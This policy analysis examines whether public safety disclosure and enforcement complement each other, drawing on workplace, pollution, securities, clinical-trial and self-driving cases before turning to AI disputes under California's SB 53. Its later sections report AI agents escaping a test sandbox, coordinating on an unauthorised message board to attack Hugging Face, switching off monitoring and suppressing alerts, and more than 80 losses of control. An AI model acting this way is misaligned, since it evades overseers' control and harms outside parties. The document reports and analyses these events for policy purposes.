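A simulation could in principle compare disclosure mandates, audits and sanctions under conditions closer to the AI market than these models allow. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, an organisation that tests their AI systems, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each month, the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product development, and the others respond to test scores and accidents. Language models make the decisions for the companies, the funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

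The simulated regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish advice, require safety disclosures, commission an audit or impose a sanction. The researchers wrote assumptions about the effects of these measures into the program. For example, a disclosure requirement makes a company's research 5% less efficient, and an audit makes it 15% less efficient for three months. Running the simulation could show what follows from these assumptions, but not whether an audit really slows research more than a disclosure requirement does. Dave and colleagues list disclosure mandates and verifying safety commitments as questions for later work, and have not yet run either comparison.

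In one run in the paper, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month after an accident of the most serious kind. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. Customers reacted first because the program lets them observe accidents and switch suppliers. Disaster victims who were never customers cannot do this. The main measure of success is how well test scores match customers' satisfaction, so it does not capture harm to third parties.

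The experiment that Dave and colleagues completed compared public tests with private ones, whose questions and scoring the companies could not see. Keeping tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and moved them further away on the other three. An inspector who keeps the questions secret may therefore get more honest results on most tests, but not all. They present this as a hypothesis to test in real markets, because they chose the scoring weights themselves.

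They also ran a small comparison of what happens when the testing organisation sells extra submissions and early access to the companies it scores. In the two runs with language models, scores matched customers' satisfaction slightly less closely. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose, on average, in 30 runs with fixed rules, and neither change was clearly different from chance.

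## Disclosure combined with enforcement in other sectors

Several regulators have added publicity to an existing system of inspections and penalties, which lets researchers measure what the publicity contributed. Studies of unsafe American workplaces, polluting Chinese factories and the accounts of American companies all found that publicity made enforcement more effective. This suggests that publicity and enforcement are complements, although none of the studies could measure what publicity would have achieved without a regulator.

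In these three studies, the public learned what officials had found or what a government monitoring system had recorded. Under SB 53, the public instead reads the developer's own account. Clinical trials and automated vehicles are closer to frontier AI because the organisation that must report also holds most of the evidence. Both cases show that such reports can omit a great deal.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

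The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. Together with its state counterparts, it inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines when a fine exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce these cutoffs, so employers were unlikely to try to stay just below them.

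*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoffs in fine size that triggered press releases to estimate how the publicity affected other employers. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, and both were inspected and heavily fined. If safety then improves more at employers around the first company, the press release is the likely reason.

An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gives the calculation. Regional offices applied the policy loosely, so a fine just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres found an average of 0.45 fewer violations if the fine was above the cutoff. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release issued. Workplaces near a company fined just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations,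 so the reduction was 73%.

Serious accidents also fell, which matters because a drop in violations alone could mean that inspectors had become more lenient, as with restaurant grades. Over the next three years, workplaces near a company fined just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of at least three workers. This estimate is less precise than the one for violations because such accidents are rare.

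In the published article, Johnson estimated that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections, whereas the draft put the figure at 40 or more. The draft's figure covered only workplaces within 5 kilometres. There were an average of 20 inspections in each such group, and Johnson estimated that a press release improved compliance at least twice as much as inspecting each workplace would have. The effect also reached more distant workplaces. In slides for a later talk, Johnson (2022) estimated that a press release improved compliance within 50 kilometres by 75% as much as inspecting each workplace would. At that rate, a press release would match 210 inspections if it influenced about 280 workplaces.

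Publicity makes each inspection more valuable, so press releases and inspections are complements in the sense defined earlier, and this comparison does not show that they are substitutes. OSHA can only publicize violations that its inspections have found, so the policy would achieve nothing if inspections stopped. An agency satisfied with existing compliance could still use the policy to save money by inspecting less often.

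Publicity worked only where someone could punish employers for a bad reputation. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, reports improvements where unions were strong and none where they were weak. In the draft, Johnson also tested whether employers were just learning which rules OSHA cared about. If so, the kinds of violation described in the press release should have fallen most, but other violations fell at least as much. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

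The large effect may depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks. Many employers had probably never heard of an OSHA fine at a neighbouring company, while AI developers closely follow news about their few competitors. Developers do employ researchers who are hard to replace, and who might have the bargaining power that unions provided in Johnson's study. But OSHA's press releases described violations that an official had confirmed. A developer's system card that left out a violation would give employees a weaker basis for complaint.

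### A list of polluters in British Columbia

In July 1990, British Columbia's environment ministry began publishing a twice-yearly list of plants that broke pollution rules or otherwise concerned it. It also continued to prosecute polluters. *Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999) compared the effects of the list and the prosecutions at 15 pulp and paper plants between 1987 and 1996. A later version appeared in a journal in 2002.

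The study used two measures of water pollution: the oxygen that bacteria use to break down the waste, which leaves less for fish, and the solid particles suspended in the water. In a year when a plant appeared once on the list for breaking the rules, its oxygen-consuming waste fell by about 1,100 kilograms a day and its suspended solids by about 1,200, reductions of roughly 11% and 14% compared with the average plant. Being listed only as a concern to the ministry had no clear effect on total emissions, and the ministry dropped that category in 1994.

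Fines had less effect than publicity. For oxygen-consuming waste, doubling the average fine would have improved compliance by 1.3% of the permitted level, compared with 6.3% for one more appearance on the list. Fines had no clear effect on suspended solids, and the number of prosecutions had no effect on either pollutant. But the ministry's 126 prosecutions produced only 17 fines, totalling 582,400 Canadian dollars, or about 34,000 each. The study is therefore weak evidence of how publicity would compare with large fines that were likely to be imposed.

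Stricter rules had a larger effect than either. In December 1990, the province tightened its pollution limits, especially for coastal plants, and raised the maximum fine from $50,000 to $3 million. Once a plant came under the new rules, its oxygen-consuming waste fell by about 3,800 to 4,500 kilograms a day, more than three times the effect of a listing. Foulon and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new limits from that of the threat of a larger fine.

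They conclude that publicity and traditional enforcement are best used as complements, meaning only that a government should use both. They estimated a separate effect for each policy and did not test whether a listing had more effect on a plant that also faced a fine. Fifteen plants would probably have been too few for such a test. The list may also look more effective than it was if plants appeared on it after unusually bad months and would have improved anyway.

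### Public and private complaints in China

A field experiment in China offers better evidence on why publicity affects enforcement. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) studied factories whose emissions were already public. Automatic monitors at 24,620 major plants send hourly readings to government websites that officials and citizens can see. More than a third of the plants still broke an emissions limit in 2019.

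The researchers randomly assigned the plants to different kinds of complaint. Whenever a plant in one group broke a limit, volunteers complained about it publicly on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter. For plants in other groups, they complained privately to the regulator or the company, and the remaining plants received no complaints from the experiment. A working-paper version, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), gives the results after eight months and nearly 3,000 violations:

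| | Public complaints | Private complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, compared with no complaint | Down more than 60% | Modest improvement |
| Concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions | Down 12.2% | Modest improvement |
| Concentration of oxygen-consuming waste in water | Down 3.7% | Modest improvement |

Public complaints did not work by giving officials new information, since the private complaints used essentially the same words and the regulator already had the readings. A further test suggests that public complaints worked by making inaction more visible. The researchers added ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Officials became 40% more likely to reply to those complaints and nearly 65% more likely to visit the factory.

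The researchers also tested whether regulators made time for these visits by neglecting other factories. They assigned 95% of the plants to receive complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that received no complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5% lower in those cities, although the difference was only weakly significant.

This result changes the previous section's example of a captured agency that acted half the time. Publication added only 2 percentage points to the 45% chance of a penalty there, because the example assumed that publicity would not affect the agency's willingness to act. If publicity also made the agency act 70% of the time, the chance of a penalty would be 0.94 × 0.7, or about 66%, and publication would add 21 points.

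Buntaine and colleagues suggest that public complaints made officials worry less about economic growth and more about unrest over pollution. An American attorney general has different worries, so the effect may differ in size. The volunteers could also cite an hourly reading above a numerical limit, while a reader who thinks a safety framework is too vague has no comparable proof of a violation. The experiment did not test the value of publishing the readings, since those were public for every plant. Many violations occurred anyway, so publication alone was not enough to prevent them.

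### The securities regulator's letters

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the financial reports of listed companies at least once every three years. If its staff find a report unclear or deficient, they send the company a comment letter, and the company must answer. Before 2004, outsiders could obtain these letters only by filing a freedom-of-information request. In June 2004, the SEC announced that it would publish them, and the first appeared online in May 2005. Publication did not change the rules that companies had to follow.

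In *The effect of enforcement transparency* (2019), Duro, Heese and Ormazabal compared reviews from before and after this change. They measured how strongly a company's share price responded to its earnings announcements, on the assumption that investors respond more to figures they find informative. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they report that the response grew by about 10% in the year after a review if the SEC published the letter. They found no substantial change after unpublished reviews.

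Companies also seem to have changed their reports. After public reviews, they relied less on accounting estimates that managers can adjust and were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The share-price effect was stronger for companies with more long-term institutional investors, who monitor reports closely. Like the strong unions in Johnson's study, these investors could make managers take the regulator's criticism seriously.

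All the unpublished reviews took place before the change and all the public ones after it, so other developments could explain part of the difference. For example, the SEC's letters became shorter and covered fewer topics, while the number of staff supervising the reviews increased. Duro and colleagues could not establish whether public scrutiny had made the SEC's staff work harder.

Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2020), in *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement*, found that companies that made large political donations were less likely to receive a letter from the SEC before 2004 and more likely to receive one afterwards. The SEC also became more likely to write to companies that later had to correct their accounts. Both changes fit the Chinese finding that officials enforce rules more firmly when the public can see what they do.

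Publication also helped shareholders sue. Among shareholder lawsuits filed after 2004, judges were less likely to dismiss those filed once the relevant letter was public, and those suits settled for larger amounts. The SEC and shareholders increasingly pursued the same companies. Hutton and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the two kinds of enforcement complement each other. Overlap alone is weak evidence for that, because two enforcers pursuing the same company may duplicate each other's work while other offenders escape. The larger settlements are better evidence that shareholders benefited from the SEC's work.

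As a check, the researchers looked at SEC investigations, which remained confidential. The overlap between investigations and shareholder lawsuits did not change after 2004, so a general change at the SEC probably does not explain their results. However, the study is a working paper, and its findings about lawsuits have limited relevance to SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law's disclosure rules.

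### Clinical trials and a duty without fines

Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results on a government website. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. Sponsors normally have one year from the end of a trial to report, and the Food and Drug Administration can fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day.

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under these rules. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% by the date of the study. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the rate of on-time reporting had not improved since mid-2018. The agency had not fined anyone, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021.

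At $10,000 a day, a sponsor 100 days late would owe $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But a fine the agency never imposes adds nothing to the expected cost of breaking the law. Many sponsors reported anyway, perhaps because they feared embarrassment, had trained staff to do it or wanted to obey the law. An earlier study of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 found that only 13% reported within a year. The later figure of 41% suggests that clear rules can help even without fines, although the two studies did not cover the same kinds of trial.

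Missed deadlines are easy to spot because the website lists each trial and the date it ended, so DeVito and his colleagues could count violations without confidential records. If the agency still imposed no fines, the main reason cannot be that it failed to detect violations. A missing system card would be just as easy to notice, but readers cannot tell from a published card whether the developer left out a test.

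The trials show only that many organisations will ignore a duty to publish if nobody enforces it. They do not show how publication affects the enforcement of safety standards. They also cannot show how much fines would have helped, because no comparable group of sponsors faced them.

### Automated vehicles and the order to report crashes

Automated driving resembles frontier AI more closely than the other cases do. A few companies operate the most advanced vehicles, whose cameras and computers record far more about a crash than a police officer can find at the scene. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. It can investigate defects and order recalls, but it needs to know about the defects first.

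In June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It covers crashes of self-driving vehicles and those with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the original order, a company had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that sent someone to hospital, and had to update the report ten days after learning of the crash. Companies reported less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly. Under the order, each violation could bring a fine of up to $22,992 a day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

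NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, in 2023 and in 2025. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and no longer required them to report minor crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage. These changes reduced paperwork, but also what officials and the public would learn about small failures that might come before a serious one.

Under the order, companies report to NHTSA, which posts much of the information online as downloadable spreadsheets. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla has routinely withheld its descriptions, whereas Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has generally let NHTSA publish them. Without these items, a reader may learn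 that a car hit a cyclist but not what the car was doing or which software was driving it.

The spreadsheets are also a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, of which 273 involved Teslas. But Tesla had many cars on the road with such systems, and those cars automatically sent it crash data. A manufacturer whose cars sent no data might never hear of a similar crash. The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from the spreadsheets alone.

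The reports are more useful as leads for investigators. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and parked cars. NHTSA learned of some from Waymo's reports under the order and of others from public sources. A year later, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The investigation benefited from both sources, but it also depended on NHTSA's power to seek a recall.

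### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of both its first report to NHTSA and its ten-day update. Cruise also showed journalists footage that ended before the dragging. In meetings with officials, its staff played a longer video without pointing out what happened at the end, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise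 intended to mislead them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service throughout the country. The penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
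| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with closer supervision for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, in an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Because the order required Cruise to report, prosecutors had a dated, written account that they could compare with the full recording. Without that requirement, they would have had to rely on what employees said, or failed to say, in a series of meetings with poor video connections.

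The three fines came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, since it could no longer carry passengers in San Francisco, its main market. The company's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the next month Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause.

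The threat of losing a permit can also discourage honesty. A company that expected a full account of the crash to end its service would have had a strong reason to leave out the worst part, as in the model of pollution charges in the previous section. The remedy in that model is a heavier penalty for concealment. Fines of $2.1 million were too small to serve as that penalty, but the suspension may have been closer to it, because the Department of Motor Vehicles cited the misrepresentation as well as the danger of the vehicles.

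Public disclosure contributed little to the discovery, because the crash report that Cruise first submitted was incomplete. The truth came out because several agencies had separate contact with the company and one told another what it had seen. The crash had also happened on a public street, with emergency workers at the scene and a badly injured survivor. A model that deceived its monitors inside a developer's offices might leave no outside witnesses, and the developer would hold all the logs.

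Officials could also suspend a permit. California, New York and Illinois do not license frontier models, so an official who discovered a similar omission by an AI developer could not impose this penalty under those states' disclosure laws.

The Cruise case shows how a duty to report and the power to penalise can support each other, but a single case cannot show whether NHTSA's order made driving safer. The order applied to all the named companies from the same date, and they then changed their software, expanded their fleets and entered new cities. A fall in crashes per mile could have come from any of these changes rather than from the order.

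### Complements, substitutes and cases that cannot tell

The table sorts the cases by what they imply about the two policies.

| Case | What publicity added to enforcement | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces | Complements, since there is nothing to publicise without an inspection |
| Complaints about Chinese factories | Violations down more than 60% | Complements, since public complaints made officials act |
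| SEC comment letters | About 10% stronger response to earnings | Complements, less certainly, because other things changed after 2004 |
| British Columbia's list | Pollution down 11–14% per listing | Cannot tell; no test of whether the list worked better alongside fines |
| Clinical-trial results | Not measured | Cannot tell; no group of sponsors faced fines |
| Automated-vehicle crash reports | Not measured | Cannot tell; one detailed case and no comparison group |

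None of the cases is good evidence that disclosure and enforcement are substitutes. British Columbia's list comes closest, because it reduced pollution while fines were small and rare, but the study does not show that larger fines would have made the list less useful.

The lack of evidence that publicity and inspection are substitutes may reflect where researchers have looked. The two are most likely to be substitutes when inspectors already find nearly every violation, but OSHA inspects fewer than one workplace in a hundred. If a government placed permanent inspectors inside five AI companies, these studies would be a poor guide to what publication would add.

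A direct test of whether inspections and publicity are complements or substitutes would compare factories with neither policy, inspections alone, publicity alone and both. Suppose factories average ten violations with neither policy, eight with inspections alone and four with both. Publicity then prevents four violations where there are inspections. If publicity alone would reduce violations from ten to seven, it prevents only three without inspections, and the policies are complements. If publicity alone would reduce violations to five, it prevents five without inspections, and the policies are substitutes. A study that observes only inspected factories cannot distinguish these cases, however precisely it measures the effect of publicity.

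Few studies have all four groups because governments rarely suspend enforcement for an experiment, particularly where people could die. They also tend to change several policies at once, as British Columbia did within six months in 1990. Inspectors are often the only source of data on violations, so there would be no data for a group without inspections. China's automatic monitors record violations without inspectors, so an experiment there could in principle vary both the number of inspections and the publicity. There are so few frontier AI developers that each group would have only about one.

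## How AI safety disclosures have figured in enforcement so far

There are few frontier developers, so the evidence on AI consists of individual cases. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, based on documents that SB 53 makes public, but the state announced no action. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no supervision) attacked another company. The victim reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the state brought its case under laws much older than SB 53.

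### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework set out safeguards for that level, including some against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, such as a model deceiving the people who monitor it.

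The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had written in the system card that these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. The Midas Project objected that the framework did not contain this condition. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its published framework.

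OpenAI told Fortune magazine that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card made its intention clear. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced a case over the allegation.

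The Midas Project needed only the developer's framework and system card to make its accusation, and SB 53 requires developers to publish both. It made the accusation in the same month as the release. If the framework had been confidential, only officials could have compared the two documents.

Publication did not settle what the framework meant or whether OpenAI had done anything dangerous. The danger depended partly on how long the model could work by itself, and OpenAI held most of the evidence. The framework's ambiguity is plausibly due to loose drafting, since OpenAI wrote that version in 2025 as a voluntary document and SB 53 made it enforceable only in January 2026. Until a court rules on such a dispute, an accused developer can reply that it meant something else by its wording.

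Developers may also learn from the episode to say less. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High without proof that it had reached that level. If OpenAI had chosen a lower rating, the Midas Project would have had no case. OpenAI's candour brought it some bad publicity but, as far as is known, no fine. A developer that wanted to avoid such publicity could rate its next model lower or add "where appropriate" to its framework.

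### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case involved an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts the open-weight models discussed earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, in a statement reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

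| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | The attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Found that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published detailed reports |
| September | California Attorney General | Announced a formal investigation |
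| 16 September | OpenAI | Published a policy on disclosing such incidents |
| Around 1 October | California Attorney General | Served a subpoena |
| Early October | OpenAI | Reported that agents in internal use could disable monitoring |
| 16 November | California Attorney General | Sued OpenAI |

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after the victim, Hugging Face, told it of the attack. Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff could detect an intruder and recognise that something unusual had happened. A small firm might not have noticed the attack, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal.

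SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to disclose anything. The attack injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Act's separate category for a model that deceives its developer does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Act also required no transparency report, because the model was unreleased. OpenAI may have reported the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services anyway, but such reports are confidential.

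The reports of 26 August disclosed much more than the first announcement. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Outsiders could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records, which would show the intrusion but not what the agents had told one another beforehand. The findings depended on OpenAI opening its own records, which no disclosure law is known to have required.

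OpenAI had strong reasons to be open by then, because its victim had already gone public, and customers and officials would have assumed the worst if it had refused to explain. This resembles the unraveling argument, in which people treat silence as bad news, but the pressure to disclose worked only because everyone already knew that OpenAI had something to tell. Other incidents came out more slowly. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

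### The laws behind California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

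A breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over "unlawful" business practices, meaning those that break some other statute. But the penalty Bonta requests comes from the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports it as $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

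The older laws probably suit the case better. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, and it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove that the company intended this. The two older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while the main remedy in SB 53 is a fine. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from unlawful practices.

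The sum at stake depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, at $5,000 each for the two OpenAI defendants together, the total would be $400,000. But a court can also count misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of a surgical implant, under this law and a related one on advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. At $5,000 each, 200,000 violations would cost the OpenAI defendants $1 billion. A developer that publishes a false assurance in California may therefore risk far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

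### What the state does with OpenAI's own words

The claim of deception centers on OpenAI's published assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

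A company that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. This is the problem in the greenwash model, where a tougher penalty for half-truths can lead a company to say nothing. Silence gives less protection against the nuisance claim, since a developer that discloses nothing can endanger the public just as much.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's warnings against it. He notes in the complaint that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he quotes current and former employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

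Bonta cites two disclosures OpenAI made after the attack as evidence that the danger continues. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The October incident looks more like the deception that SB 53 requires developers to report to the emergency office than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents were in ordinary use rather than in a test. Whether it met the full definition would depend on how much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

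### What the state says OpenAI withheld

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that, during an official inquiry, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta told the press that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control reported by the company, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but neither the public nor, it seems, the state can tell without a description of each.

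Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports his office's claim that "detailed questions" went unanswered.

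If this is accurate, a subpoena produced one important figure but few of the facts behind it. It also suggests that officials would learn little from an incident report under SB 53, which only has to include a short, plain description. Four months after the attack, the state says it still does not know the full extent of the problem, even though OpenAI has published a technical report, cooperated with outside investigators and received a legally binding demand for information. Bonta's office has asked anyone else with relevant information to come forward.

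None of these allegations has been tested in court. The state makes them all "on information and belief", meaning that it believes they are true but lacks first-hand knowledge. A week after the state filed, Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### OpenAI's reply and the price of candour

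OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including the technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said that it would keep working with the Attorney General. When the subpoena arrived, he had said that OpenAI would provide information about the attack and that it had notified the organisations affected by other incidents. His statements are hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of stonewalling, and the two sides' exchange is not public.

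The lawsuit is some evidence that developers are punished for candour, since Bonta quotes disclosures that OpenAI might have avoided making. But OpenAI would have faced an investigation without them, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack and OpenAI's part in it was too large to hide for long. Bonta also complains that OpenAI concealed information, so a developer could equally conclude that OpenAI should have told him more.

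The lawsuit may do more to discourage reports of incidents that nobody outside the company has seen. Suppose disclosing an incident adds $1 million to what a developer expects to pay in court, and concealing it costs $5 million if someone finds out. The developer gains by disclosing only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Hugging Face could see the intruders on its own servers, so discovery was likely in that case. When agents switch off monitoring inside a developer's offices, the chance of discovery might be only 5%, and the developer would not report the incident.

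Yet OpenAI published an incident of that kind within days or weeks of receiving the subpoena. Its new policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain" may fully explain this. OpenAI may also have published the incident because the subpoena made eventual discovery much more likely. If so, an official's confidential demand led to a public disclosure, and the two worked as complements.

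### Investigations by other states

Reuters reports that attorneys general in several other states are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a demand from a coalition of states after the Hugging Face breach. As far as is known, these officials had no confidential reports from California, so they probably relied mainly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the November lawsuit names only OpenAI.

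Public statements have also helped states in consumer cases. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The Florida Attorney General makes the allegations about the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge, and all others on information and belief. A company's statements to the public are easy to obtain, so a state can start a deception case with proof of what the company said. It still has to show that the statement was misleading, which usually requires records that only the company has, or injured people who come forward.

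Officials can learn of some dangers without any disclosure by the developer. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into sexually explicit images that people had made with xAI's model Grok without the consent of those shown. The images were circulating on X, where victims and journalists could see them. Officials depend far more on developers' records when a model behaves dangerously in a test or in internal use.

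The disclosures have also had a political effect. In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including California Attorney General Bonta, urged Congress to immediately regulate the largest AI models. Bonta said they did so because of warnings from insiders and recent reports of serious cyber incidents at several frontier developers.

### Incident reports in Europe and Australia

European law requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether this duty covers what happened in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that this doubt may help explain why OpenAI did not report the May incident at the software library RubyGems.

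An intrusion into a software library may cause none of the harms that the AI Act counts as serious incidents, even if the intruder could have corrupted programs that thousands of companies use. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but its example is the theft of model weights, where the developer is the victim of the attack, not its source.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If an agent escapes from a test and damages real computers, the developer can argue that the duty had not begun because the model was not yet for sale. SB 53 has a similar gap, and lawmakers in both cases expected most of the danger to come from models that customers use.

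The European Commission has since turned to requests for information. The Act lets it demand documents from developers and, since August 2026, fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers. When the Commission makes a request, the developer no longer decides whether an event was serious enough to mention, but the Commission has to know what to ask about. It could ask about the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents because they had become public. An incident that no outsider had heard of would come up only in answer to a very broad question.

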